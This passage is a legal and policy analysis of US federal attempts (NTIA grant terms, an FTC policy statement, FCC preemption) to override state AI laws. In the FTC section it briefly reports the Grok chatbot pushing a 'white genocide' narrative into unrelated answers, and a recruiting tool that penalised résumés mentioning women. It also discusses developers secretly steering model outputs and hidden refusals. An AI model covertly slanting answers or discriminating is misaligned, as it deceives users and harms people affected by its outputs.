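On 3 September the agency published a notice inviting states to propose more network projects for locations that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no condition about AI laws in the notice. The order would not require one, because it denies states non-deployment funds and the new round pays for deployment. A day later the agency was saying that states should not expect the remaining guidance soon, as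 Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.

Republicans may be part of the reason for the delay. Senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine wrote to Commerce in March asking for another round of network building, and Fischer also wants to spend leftover money on precision farming. Governors Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, both Republicans, publicly criticized the preemption plan. Listing a Republican state's chatbot law would put money for some of these officials' states at risk, but leaving out Republican states would make the list look partisan in court.

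### California takes the money and disputes the terms

The NTIA has already tied BEAD money to state policy on another subject. Term 50 of its *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) makes each state promise not to enforce laws on prices or net neutrality against internet providers that win BEAD money. Net neutrality is the principle that providers should treat all websites and apps alike.

The promise protects a provider and its affiliates everywhere in the state, not just in the subsidized projects, and lasts until ten years after the end of the year in which the provider's grant closes. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, put the total at 14 years and noted that the promise also covers laws the state has not yet passed. Each state must write the promise into its contracts so that a provider can enforce it. A state that omits or changes the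 clause risks its whole award, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*.

The NTIA bases Term 50 on its power to issue guidance that ensures "timely and effective" projects. It cites economic research that net neutrality rules discourage investment in fiber, and argues that a provider burdened by state rules in Los Angeles might default on a project in the mountains. It also reasons that because Congress barred the NTIA from regulating broadband prices, Congress could not have wanted states to regulate them.

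That last step is doubtful. The same statute requires every provider that builds a network with BEAD money to offer a low-cost plan, which each state defines subject to the NTIA's approval. It also requires states to choose providers that can comply with state law. Under the NTIA's own terms, the statute prevails over Term 50 wherever the two conflict.

California had the most to give up because it has the country's strongest net neutrality law. Most of its $1.42 billion grant would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, so the promise would cover many of the companies the law was written to restrain. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). That figure is an upper bound from an opponent of the terms, but even a tenth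 of it would exceed the grant.

On 3 November California became the last state to accept BEAD money. Its utilities commission sent the Commerce Department a letter with the acceptance, calling the terms vague and denying that they override state law. The state still wants to enforce net neutrality and its rules on carriers of last resort, the phone companies that must serve anyone who asks, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The title of Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) suggests that two days later the administration was giving the letter little weight.

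A letter of this kind does not normally change a grant agreement. It does help California argue later that it never knowingly gave up its laws, though a state that objected to a term in writing can hardly claim to have overlooked it. California's stronger argument is that a state's signature cannot give the NTIA a power that Congress withheld. A court might first hear that argument in an ordinary contract dispute, if California enforced its law against a company such as Comcast and the company pointed to the promise in its contract.

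If California wins, an AI condition would have very little support, because price and net neutrality rules at least govern the companies that build the networks. A ruling for the NTIA would help the administration less than a loss would hurt it, since the administration would still have to connect a law on hiring software or chatbots to laying cable. Politically, the episode favors the administration, because every state took the money, including the one with the most reason to refuse.

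### Grants from other agencies

The administration's legal position is stronger on other agencies' discretionary grants, which section 5(b) of the order covers. In a 2019 case from Los Angeles, the Ninth Circuit allowed the Justice Department to give cities competing for police hiring grants extra points if they promised to help with immigration enforcement. A city without those points could still win a grant, and Congress had left the choice among applicants to the department. Three months later the same court ruled against two of Sessions's terms on the formula grants.

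An agency could copy that method by scoring states higher if they have no AI law that conflicts with the order. This approach would be safest with grants that involve AI, such as money for AI research or for training workers to use AI. A flat ban across all grants would have the same problem as the Homeland Security terms that Smith rejected.

It is often unclear who could sign the non-enforcement agreement that the order suggests for states with existing AI laws. A governor or a state agency usually applies for the grant, but an independently elected attorney general may be the only official who can enforce the law, as in Colorado. None of them can normally suspend a statute, so a resident or a legislator could ask a state court to strike down the agreement. The agreement also wouldn't stop private lawsuits under laws that let injured people sue, such as California's law on companion chatbots.

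States would have an easier route to court over AI conditions on most other grants than over those on BEAD, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers most other grants. In a dispute over canceled health research grants, the Supreme Court in August 2025 let a district court review the agency's policy but sent claims for the canceled money toward the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards damages. A state that objects to an AI condition therefore has good reason to sue when the agency announces it, before any money stops.

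## Can the Federal Trade Commission treat a state AI law as a requirement to deceive?

The FTC can argue that a state AI law requires deception, but it would probably lose in court. The agency accepts that a company may steer an AI system away from what users expect if it tells them clearly. A company can therefore obey both governments by making the changes a state requires and telling its customers about them.

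### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938 without defining them, and the FTC (1983) explained its reading of "deceptive" in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Under its three-part test, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead, if consumers acting reasonably would be misled, and if the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. A claim that would fool only the most careless buyer does not count.

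Workado, for example, advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was right only about 53 percent of the time on ordinary writing, and the company settled. The FTC did not have to prove that Workado meant to mislead anyone.

Companies also make claims by implication. Kraft advertised in the 1980s that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. The FTC found that viewers would expect each slice to contain the calcium in five ounces of milk, but processing removes about 30 percent of that calcium. A federal appeals court agreed in 1992 that the FTC could read the implied claim directly from the advertisements. When an implied claim is less plain, the agency needs outside evidence of what customers understood, such as a survey.

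### From deception to preemption

The FTC's AI theory relies heavily on implied claims. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal that it released on 1 July and published at 91 Fed. Reg. 41,638, the agency gets from deception to preemption in four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, outright and by implication, that their systems aim for the best output they can produce. Users therefore expect accurate answers.
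2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal misleads those users about something that matters to them.
3. A state law can push a company into this kind of steering, and a wish to obey the state is no defense.
4. A state law that forces a company to mislead its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, so federal law displaces it.

The FTC's main example of steering is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported the broader implication that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses may be illegal. The FTC excludes hallucinations, false answers caused by a model's technical limits, because nobody designed them.

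The consumer-protection part of this theory has merit. A buyer cannot inspect a model's training and usually has no way to notice a slight, consistent slant. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. If a company deliberately made its chatbot do this while advertising it as truth-seeking, deception law would be a sensible remedy.

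Supporters can also point out that a state cannot excuse a company from federal law. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office for most of Trump's first term, accepted both points in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He still advised the agency to delete its preemption analysis.

### What users expect

The FTC's evidence that users expect undistorted accuracy comes mainly from advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sayyed objected that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, vague boasting that the FTC's own 1983 test treats as harmless. The agency also cited a *Forbes* column reporting that over 90 percent of users do not fact-check AI answers. That figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it is weak evidence of what they think the developer trained the model to do.

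The FTC also conceded that users expect a chatbot to balance several goals. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, quotes the agency's list of these goals, which includes succinctness, clarity and relevance as well as accuracy. The FTC therefore has to explain why balancing accuracy against brevity is normal but balancing it against fairness is deceptive. It acknowledged in a footnote that the line between the two "may be difficult to draw".

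There is often no accurate answer against which to measure a chatbot's output. After its first round of training, a model predicts text but is not much use as an assistant. Developers then train it on human judgments about which answers are better, so every commercial chatbot reflects somebody's choices. A distorted answer about whether to leave a marriage is harder to identify than a wrong date, and the FTC counts relationship advice among the uses for which people trust these systems.

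The theory would therefore work best against a company that promised factual answers but secretly trained its model to misstate the facts, and would be much weaker against one that had published its rules on bias, as many developers do.

### What Colorado's law requires

The FTC uses Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that compels distortion. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency wrote in a footnote that the 2026 version, which replaced the original, "poses many of the same concerns."

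The new law does not order anyone to change an AI system's output. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers to give documentation to businesses that use their systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and require those businesses to notify the people affected. If someone wins a discrimination case under existing state law, the court can divide the fault between the developer and the business, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by three digital-rights groups. The filing adds that the developer is responsible only for uses it intended or promoted.

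That provision is what worries the FTC. As Arnold & Porter explained, a developer that might have to pay for a customer's discriminatory decisions has a reason to adjust its model in advance. That is true, but every liability rule gives companies a reason to change their products. The federal rule against hiring tests that needlessly screen out one group creates the same incentive. If such an incentive amounted to a requirement to deceive, the hiring rule would force companies to break the federal law against deception.

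Some state laws dictate what a chatbot tells people. California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. This adds a true statement to the output, which is difficult to describe as deception.

### A résumé screener, with and without disclosure

Suppose a developer sells software that picks applicants for interviews, and trains it on an employer's past hiring decisions. Of 500 men and 500 women who apply, the software selects 150 men (30 percent) and 90 women (18 percent). The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 percent is a sign of possible discrimination.

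The developer finds that the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, because the employer rarely hired such people. It tests this factor and finds that gaps do not predict job performance. The developer removes the factor, and the software now picks 126 men and 114 women, which raises the ratio to about 90 percent.

| What the developer does | Under Colorado's law from 2027 | Under the FTC's theory |
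|---|---|---|
| Leaves the software alone | Legal with the required documents and notices, though the developer may share the fault if an applicant wins a discrimination case | No deception |
| Removes the factor and tells nobody | The law neither requires nor forbids the change | Possibly deceptive, depending on what the developer promised |
| Removes the factor and tells the employer prominently | Same as above | No deception |

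Whether the silent change deceives the employer depends on the advertising. The new version breaks a promise to find "the people you would have hired", but it keeps a promise to find the best workers at least as well as the old version did. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* criticizes the FTC for assuming that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate. A recruiting tool that Amazon was developing is a counterexample. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" because the company had mostly hired men, and removing that penalty did not make any correct answer wrong.

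The developer could disclose the change by stating on the results page, "This tool ignores gaps in work history." The sentence is factual, and nothing in Colorado's law forbids it. The FTC also expects disclosures to reach other people a company uses the system on. The notice that Colorado makes employers send to applicants would be a natural place for the same sentence.

A developer might take the cruder approach of adding points to every woman's score. Disclosing the adjustment would not make it legal, because a federal civil rights statute has banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex since 1991. Colorado's law does not require such adjustments.

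A company would be unable to obey both governments only if a state required it to alter an answer and also barred it from mentioning the alteration. The three digital-rights groups pointed out that the FTC had named no state law that requires deception.

The FTC's fallback is to argue a looser kind of conflict, in which a state law obstructs a federal purpose. Arnold & Porter suggested the agency might argue that state liability pushes developers into adjustments that are hard to explain fully to users, which makes undisclosed distortion more common. This argument may have some merit for a general-purpose model with thousands of small adjustments. But the federal purpose is to stop companies from misleading people, and the FTC can pursue that by suing a company that hides its adjustments, without first removing the state law.

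### What courts have decided about the FTC and state law

The FTC has won two cases in which a company relied on what state law allowed. Spiegel, a catalog retailer, sued customers for unpaid bills in Illinois courts even when they lived far away. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat this as unfair even if Illinois law permitted it. In 1985 another appeals court upheld an FTC rule that banned harsh terms in consumer loans, such as claims on a borrower's household goods, which many states had allowed. Lenders could obey both the rule and state law by leaving out the terms. Both rulings support the FTC's view that state law does not excuse deception, but neither involved a state law that required the conduct.

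The FTC lost when it targeted state laws directly. In 1989 it adopted a rule against state restrictions on optometrists, such as bans on opening a practice inside a store, after concluding that the restrictions raised prices without improving care. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the rule in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990). Section 5 covers persons, partnerships and corporations, and the court held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person". The FTC could answer that it now proposes to act against AI companies, not Colorado, but the practical result it wants is the same, because Colorado would be unable to enforce its own statute.

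A tobacco case is even closer. Smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris under the state's deceptive practices law over cigarettes sold as "light". In the First Circuit's *Good v. Altria Group, Inc* (2007), the company argued, among other things, that the FTC's "comprehensive, nationwide program" on tar and nicotine disclosures displaced the state claims. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, filed under President George W. Bush, opposed that argument. The Supreme Court ruled for the smokers 5 to 4 in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), holding that the FTC's industry guidance and its settlements with individual companies did not displace Maine's law. The dissenters relied on a cigarette-labeling statute, not on FTC policy.

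A policy statement is no more binding than that guidance. The FTC cited one decision in its preemption discussion, a 1988 case about a Michigan law on natural gas pipelines. Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over the pipelines' rates and facilities, and the Court found that Michigan was intruding on that control. Section 5, by contrast, is a short ban that covers almost every industry and does not mention AI.

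The history of consumer law also counts against the FTC. In the 1960s the agency helped draft a model deceptive practices law for states to adopt, and every state now has a deceptive practices law. Many of these laws direct judges to follow the FTC's interpretations. It would be strange if Congress had meant Section 5 to override laws that the FTC encouraged. The state attorneys general who commented on the proposal made the related point that federal and state law can govern AI together.

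Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the FTC bind companies by adopting rules that "define with specificity" which practices are deceptive, after hearings and on a full record. Sayyed recommended that route. The digital-rights groups thought a rule would also fail, because nothing in Section 18 lets the agency set national standards for what AI systems tell people. They are probably right about a rule on accuracy in general. A narrow rule, such as one requiring developers to reveal adjustments that contradict their advertising, would be much safer legally, but it would displace hardly any state law.

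### The free speech objection

The First Amendment lets the government punish false advertising but leaves officials very little power to decide which opinions are distorted. The digital-rights groups imagined the FTC applying the same policy to newspapers. Because readers expect newspapers to report the truth, an editor with an undisclosed ideology would have to change the coverage or print a prominent warning, which no court would allow. The groups also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not "un-bias" private expression, although that case concerned social media feeds and did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI.

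Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply would succeed if the FTC were challenging a specific false promise, but it is harder to make for a proposal whose examples all target one political side. Sayyed noted that the FTC's examples concern equity, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote excuses refusals to produce legally unprotected material and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Yet a user who runs into a hidden safety refusal also does not get what she asked for. The digital-rights groups cited Grok's South Africa episode and wrote that the FTC had taken no action against xAI.

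The required disclosure also has a constitutional problem. A government can usually make a company state a plain fact, such as "This tool ignores gaps in work history," but it probably can't make a company say that it puts ideology before accuracy, because the company may sincerely believe that its adjustments make the tool more accurate. A final version could avoid most of this problem by accepting factual descriptions in the company's own words.

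States should be careful about how far they endorse these arguments. If a developer's design choices are protected speech, a state law that changes a model's answers is also open to attack. Sayyed made this point using *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a Colorado therapist who challenged the state's limits on what counselors may tell young clients. A company that objects to a state's control over its chatbot has a stronger claim under the First Amendment than under Section 5.

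The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the conduct state AI laws regulate is more likely to be deceptive than compliance with those laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. TechFreedom (2026), which usually favors light regulation, had warned in March that the agency's AI cases did not seem to have produced a single decision on the merits. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception summarized decades of rulings, but there was no comparable body of law on AI.

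### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version or brought a case against a company for steering an AI system to satisfy a state. The AI cases it cited in the proposal were about ordinary advertising claims, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. It also cited its December 2025 decision to cancel a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service, as evidence that it did not want to burden the industry.

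The December 2025 order leaves Chairman Andrew Ferguson some room in drafting the final version. It tells the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws, but it does not require the agency to conclude that this happens often. The agency could comply by naming only state laws that prevent a company from telling users about the change.

The proposal may influence companies even as a draft, because an FTC investigation is expensive whether or not the theory behind it is sound. According to Arnold & Porter, the risk extends to businesses that adapt someone else's model for their own customers. The firm could not tell whether the FTC would accept a general notice, such as one stating that a system's outputs comply with anti-discrimination law. In June 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would let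 people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into changing what their systems produce.

A cautious developer will probably keep following state law and describe its adjustments more openly. That would protect it from the FTC, but it would make it very hard for the developer to claim later that Section 5 had made Colorado's law impossible to obey.

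## Can the Federal Communications Commission override state AI laws?

The FCC can override a state law that keeps a company from offering telephone service, but few state AI laws come close to doing that. Most regulate software companies, over which the FCC has little authority. In a long dispute over net neutrality, courts held that where the FCC cannot regulate, it generally cannot stop states from regulating either.

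### Phone calls and websites

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 divided communications services into two classes. A telecommunications service, such as phone service, carries information between points the customer chooses and delivers it unchanged. An information service, such as voicemail or a search engine, lets people generate, store, process or retrieve information over such a connection.

The FCC's power over a service depends on whether the service is classified as a telecommunications service or an information service. The FCC regulates providers of telecommunications services as common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms and get permission before they abandon a service. It can regulate information services only as needed to carry out duties that Congress gave it elsewhere.

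Home internet service fits both descriptions. A provider such as Comcast carries a customer's data unchanged, but it also processes information, for example by turning a web address into the number computers use to find the site. In 2002 the FCC classed cable internet as an information service. The Supreme Court accepted that classification in 2005 under *Chevron* because the statute was ambiguous.

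### Ten years of net neutrality

In 2010 the FCC barred internet providers from blocking websites, and wired providers from discriminating unreasonably among them. A federal appeals court threw out most of those rules in January 2014 because the FCC was treating the providers as common carriers without classifying them that way. In February 2015 the FCC solved that problem by voting 3 to 2 to classify internet access as a telecommunications service, and it banned providers from blocking or slowing traffic and from selling fast lanes.

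A new Republican majority reversed this in December 2017, also by 3 to 2. Brendan Carr, now the chairman, voted for the repeal. The FCC again classified internet access as an information service, dropped the bans and barred states from adopting rules like the ones it had repealed. It argued, much as the White House does about AI laws, that internet traffic constantly crosses state lines, so a provider might have to run its whole network by the strictest state's rules.

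California's legislature responded with SB 822, which restored the 2015 protections within the state and went somewhat further. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. California agreed a few weeks later not to enforce the law until the courts had reviewed the FCC's repeal.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (October 2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down, by 2 votes to 1, its blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had taken internet access out of the class of services it had power to regulate, and the majority found no other statute that let it override state rules. The majority wrote that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

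Judge Stephen Williams dissented on that point. He thought that Congress, by letting the FCC choose light regulation, must also have let it protect that choice from state rules, since otherwise the most restrictive state would set the policy for everyone. This is a serious practical objection, but the majority, relying on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, answered that an agency does not gain power because its policy is sensible.

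The majority did leave the FCC free to argue later that a particular state law conflicted with its order. The Justice Department's suit against California might have tested this, but the Biden administration dropped it in February 2021. Internet providers continued their own suit, *ACA Connects v. Bonta*, and lost in the Ninth Circuit in January 2022. They argued that SB 822 conflicted with the federal decision not to regulate. The court answered that the FCC had given up its power to regulate, rather than choosing not to use it, so California's law had nothing federal to conflict with.

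New York went further and required providers to offer low-income households internet access for about $15 a month. In April 2024 another federal appeals court upheld that law too, for much the same reason, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Under Biden, the FCC voted 3 to 2 in April 2024 to classify internet access as a telecommunications service again and bring back the federal rules. Carr voted no. The Sixth Circuit struck down the new rules in January 2025. Following *Loper Bright*, the judges decided for themselves what the 1996 definitions meant, and concluded that internet providers offer an information service.

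That ruling pleased opponents of net neutrality, but it makes Carr's position on AI harder to defend. A chairman could once gain power over internet access by reclassifying it. Unless another court disagrees with the Sixth Circuit, that option is gone, and the FCC has no regulated internet service it could attach a chatbot policy to.

### A different line of cases

A company that wants to get around *Mozilla* has one helpful precedent. Minnesota tried to apply its telephone rules to the cable company Charter's internet-based phone service. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit held that this was an information service and ruled against the state, reasoning that state regulation of such services conflicts with a federal policy of leaving them unregulated.

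Read literally, that reasoning covers chatbots. It would help the administration more than anything in *Mozilla*, because it makes the FCC's lack of regulation a reason to displace state law. xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on fake nude images is before the same appeals court, but the company has made only free-speech arguments.

The precedent probably cannot support that argument. Almost every website is an information service, and states have applied consumer protection, privacy and gambling laws to websites for decades. In 2019 the Supreme Court declined Minnesota's request to review the decision, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. Judges outside the Eighth Circuit do not have to follow its decision.

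### Chattanooga's fiber network

The FCC also lost when it tried to override states for the opposite purpose, expanding internet service. Chattanooga's city-owned electric company ran a fiber network and wanted to serve neighboring communities, but Tennessee law confined it to the area where it sold electricity. Wilson, North Carolina, faced similar limits. In February 2015 the FCC preempted parts of both states' laws, citing Section 706 of the 1996 act, under which it must encourage the spread of advanced communications by removing barriers to investment.

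The Sixth Circuit reversed the FCC in *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016). Section 706 does not mention preemption, and the court held that the FCC needed a clear statement from Congress to interfere between a state and its own cities. The ruling would help a state most if the FCC tried to preempt the state's rules on how its own agencies use AI. It matters less for laws that regulate private companies, which do not involve a state's control over its own government.

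The case is still a reason to doubt that general statutory language would let the FCC preempt state AI laws. Section 706 at least directs the agency to promote broadband, while no section of the Communications Act directs it to promote AI.

### What Section 253 allows

Carr has relied mainly on Section 253 of the Communications Act. Under subsection (a), no state or local legal requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide a telecommunications service. Congress wrote Section 253 in 1996 to end local telephone monopolies.

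The section has exceptions that let states keep competitively neutral requirements necessary to protect public safety, consumers, service quality or universal access to phone service. States may also manage their streets and charge fair fees for cables that run under them. If a requirement breaks the rule and no exception applies, the FCC must preempt it after public comment, but only as far as necessary to correct the violation.

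The FCC has used this power against state and local measures that gave one phone company an exclusive franchise, protected rural companies from competitors, or charged twice for the use of the same land. In each case the state or city was regulating a company's ability to sell phone service.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to look for state AI rules that interfere with its work. At a conference that September, Carr said that the FCC could step in if a state law was "prohibiting the deployment of 'modern infrastructure'", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025). The statute protects telecommunications services, a narrower category. Carr also conceded that the agency's authority "declines when you get to social media", and chatbots are at least as far from the telephone network as social media is.

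Two weeks later the FCC opened an inquiry, a preliminary step in which an agency asks questions before proposing anything. The inquiry, *Build America* (2025), mostly concerns the permits and fees companies face when they lay cable, but in one sentence the FCC asks whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wired telecommunications services.

A companion notice on wireless networks went a little further. It was a formal proposal, which can lead directly to rules, and in it the FCC asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting state AI regulations, as quoted in HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). The FCC suggested two possible bases, Section 253 and Section 332(c)(7), the second of which limits how local governments decide where cell towers go. The request suggests that the agency may not have had a convincing theory of its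 own.

### The industry's reading and the states' reply

Phone and internet companies want a broad reading of Section 253. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group for competitive network companies, argued that a state violates it by doing anything that will "materially inhibit or limit" a provider. The FCC has used that test for years, and the Ninth Circuit accepted its use in 2020. INCOMPAS also wanted the inquiry to cover AI that providers use to detect spam and fraud, route calls, serve customers and manage workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's similar list included networks that detect and repair their own faults.

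Some of these uses are essential. A modern phone network handles far too many calls for people to screen them for fraud. A state law that made automated screening impractical would interfere with telephone service, whatever the law was called.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia answered on 17 December 2025, six days after Trump signed the December 2025 order. Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, are Republicans, and Tennessee had beaten the FCC over Chattanooga's network. In their *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), they argued that AI is software and "a classic information service". They quoted *Mozilla* and pointed out that the Sixth Circuit had described websites and search engines as undisputed information services.

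They also objected that the FCC had not defined AI, named any state law or identified any harm to a phone company. They wrote that if the FCC could preempt all state oversight of AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations.

The argument from *Mozilla* does not fully rebut the industry's position. In that case the FCC had no statute that displaced state law, but Section 253 does displace it. The section covers any state "legal requirement", so a zoning rule or a tax can violate it even though the FCC does not regulate land or taxes. Whether a state AI law violates Section 253 therefore depends on whether it prevents someone from providing phone service, not on how AI is classified.

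The attorneys general have a stronger argument there. They described AI-enabled technologies as "users of telecommunications", just as a business with a phone line is. A law on AI-generated rents or political deepfakes restricts what people do over the network but doesn't stop anyone from running the network.

Harold Feld of Public Knowledge wrote that it "isn't even a close call" whether the FCC can preempt state AI rules, as reported in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. Broadband is now an information service too, so the FCC has to find a telephone service that the state law affects. The agency usually replies that companies often sell phone and internet service over the same cable, and that Section 253 protects the shared cable. This argument works well for rules about digging trenches, but it helps much less with a law on hiring software, which does not regulate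 the cable.

The FCC also says that it may declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with Section 253 without examining each one. It relies on its own 2018 ruling against local freezes on construction permits, which the Ninth Circuit upheld. The FCC could rule on all the freezes together because each one stops construction. State AI laws have no common effect, so a single ruling on all of them would be very hard to defend.

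### What evidence would make a ruling plausible

A Section 253 case against a single AI law is easier to imagine. The FCC asked providers to name the law, describe how it has prevented them from offering service, explain why no exception applies and supply supporting facts. According to the attorneys general, the Ninth Circuit has required an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one.

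The precedent most favorable to the AI industry concerns fees. In 2018 the FCC decided that cities violated Section 253 when they charged wireless companies more than it cost to host small antennas on their streets. No single fee made service impossible, but the FCC reasoned that the fees together used up money that companies would have spent on networks elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2020. In principle, the same reasoning could apply to the cost of complying with state AI laws.

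In that case, though, the FCC had an estimate from Corning, which makes optical fiber, that capping the fees would save $2 billion in five years and lead to another $2.4 billion of investment. A phone company challenging an AI law would need a comparable estimate for that law and would have to separate the cost of complying from what it would spend on testing its software anyway.

Suppose a state required a person to approve every automated decision that could interrupt a customer's service. A regional phone company with 60 technicians uses software that reroutes calls around damaged cables 2,000 times a day. If each approval takes five minutes, the company needs about 167 extra hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Callers also wait five minutes for rerouting that used to take seconds.

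The company would have a good case if it could show these figures from its own records and a planned expansion that it canceled because of the law. The state would answer that the rule applied equally to all carriers and protected the quality of service. The state would also need evidence, such as an outage caused by unsupervised software. Even if the company won, the FCC could preempt the approval rule only as it applied to phone networks, so hospitals and banks would still have to follow it.

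| State law | Effect on phone service | Chance of a valid Section 253 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on safety protocols for frontier models | None that is direct, since it regulates AI developers | Very low |
| Colorado's law from 2027, on notices about important decisions | A phone company that hires with AI must notify applicants | Very low |
| Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images | None | Very low |
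| The imaginary approval rule | Slows repairs and adds a large staffing cost | Reasonable, with records to prove it |

New York's $15 internet law shows why both halves of the test matter. When the law took effect in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state. That withdrawal is strong evidence of prohibition, but the service was internet access, which Section 253 does not protect on its own.

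The FCC has stronger tools than Section 253 for AI used in phone calls. Federal rules let phone companies use automated analysis to block suspected scam calls, and a state ban on such blocking would conflict with them. In February 2024, after robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on robocalls. The FCC has these powers because Congress gave it authority over calls, and they do not extend to the developer that built the voice.

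### California's copper telephone lines

A dispute over copper telephone lines shows how the FCC behaves when it does regulate the service. Phone companies want to retire the lines because they are expensive to maintain. Under Section 214 of the Communications Act, the companies need the FCC's permission to end a service. California has its own rules and is less willing than the FCC to accept a cellular connection as a replacement for a landline.

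In March 2026 the FCC announced in an order that state mandates that conflict with its permission are subject to preemption. In May, AT&T asked the FCC to use that power against California (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules*). In July the FCC approved AT&T's plan to shut down copper service from 360 wire centers, the buildings where local lines meet, which serve nearly 200,000 customers, although California still had not approved it.

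On 20 November the FCC ruled that California could not stop AT&T. It was the first time the agency had used the authority it claimed in March (Neenan, 2026, *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules*). California had already challenged the March order in June, and by the end of November it had sued over the new ruling too (Neenan, 2026, *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order*).

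California's utilities regulator makes the same argument about copper phone lines that the attorneys general make about AI. It told the FCC that Congress would have had to be "unmistakably clear" before the agency could take over the state's power to protect its residents, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Regulator Suing FCC Over Copper Preemption Rule*. The argument is weaker for copper than for AI because the FCC has express power over when carriers can end phone service, and it gave AT&T a specific permission that California was blocking. The state's best reply is that Congress left in-state service to the states, and the same copper wire carries both local and long-distance calls.

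In a single paragraph of its 2025 inquiry, the FCC asked about state laws that make carriers keep old phone service and state laws on AI. Within fourteen months it had overridden a state on phone service, through a separate proceeding, but had taken no visible step on AI. Losing the copper case would make an AI ruling look hopeless, while winning would help only slightly, because Section 214 has no counterpart for AI.

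### A federal disclosure standard

The December 2025 order also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would address the subject of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act much more directly than a Section 253 ruling could.

The day after Trump signed the order, Carr posted that the FCC would open a proceeding, as Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. At a Senate hearing the following week, he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes". Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, told Klobuchar that its authority was "very dubious". Without a comprehensive federal framework, Gomez said, "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt."

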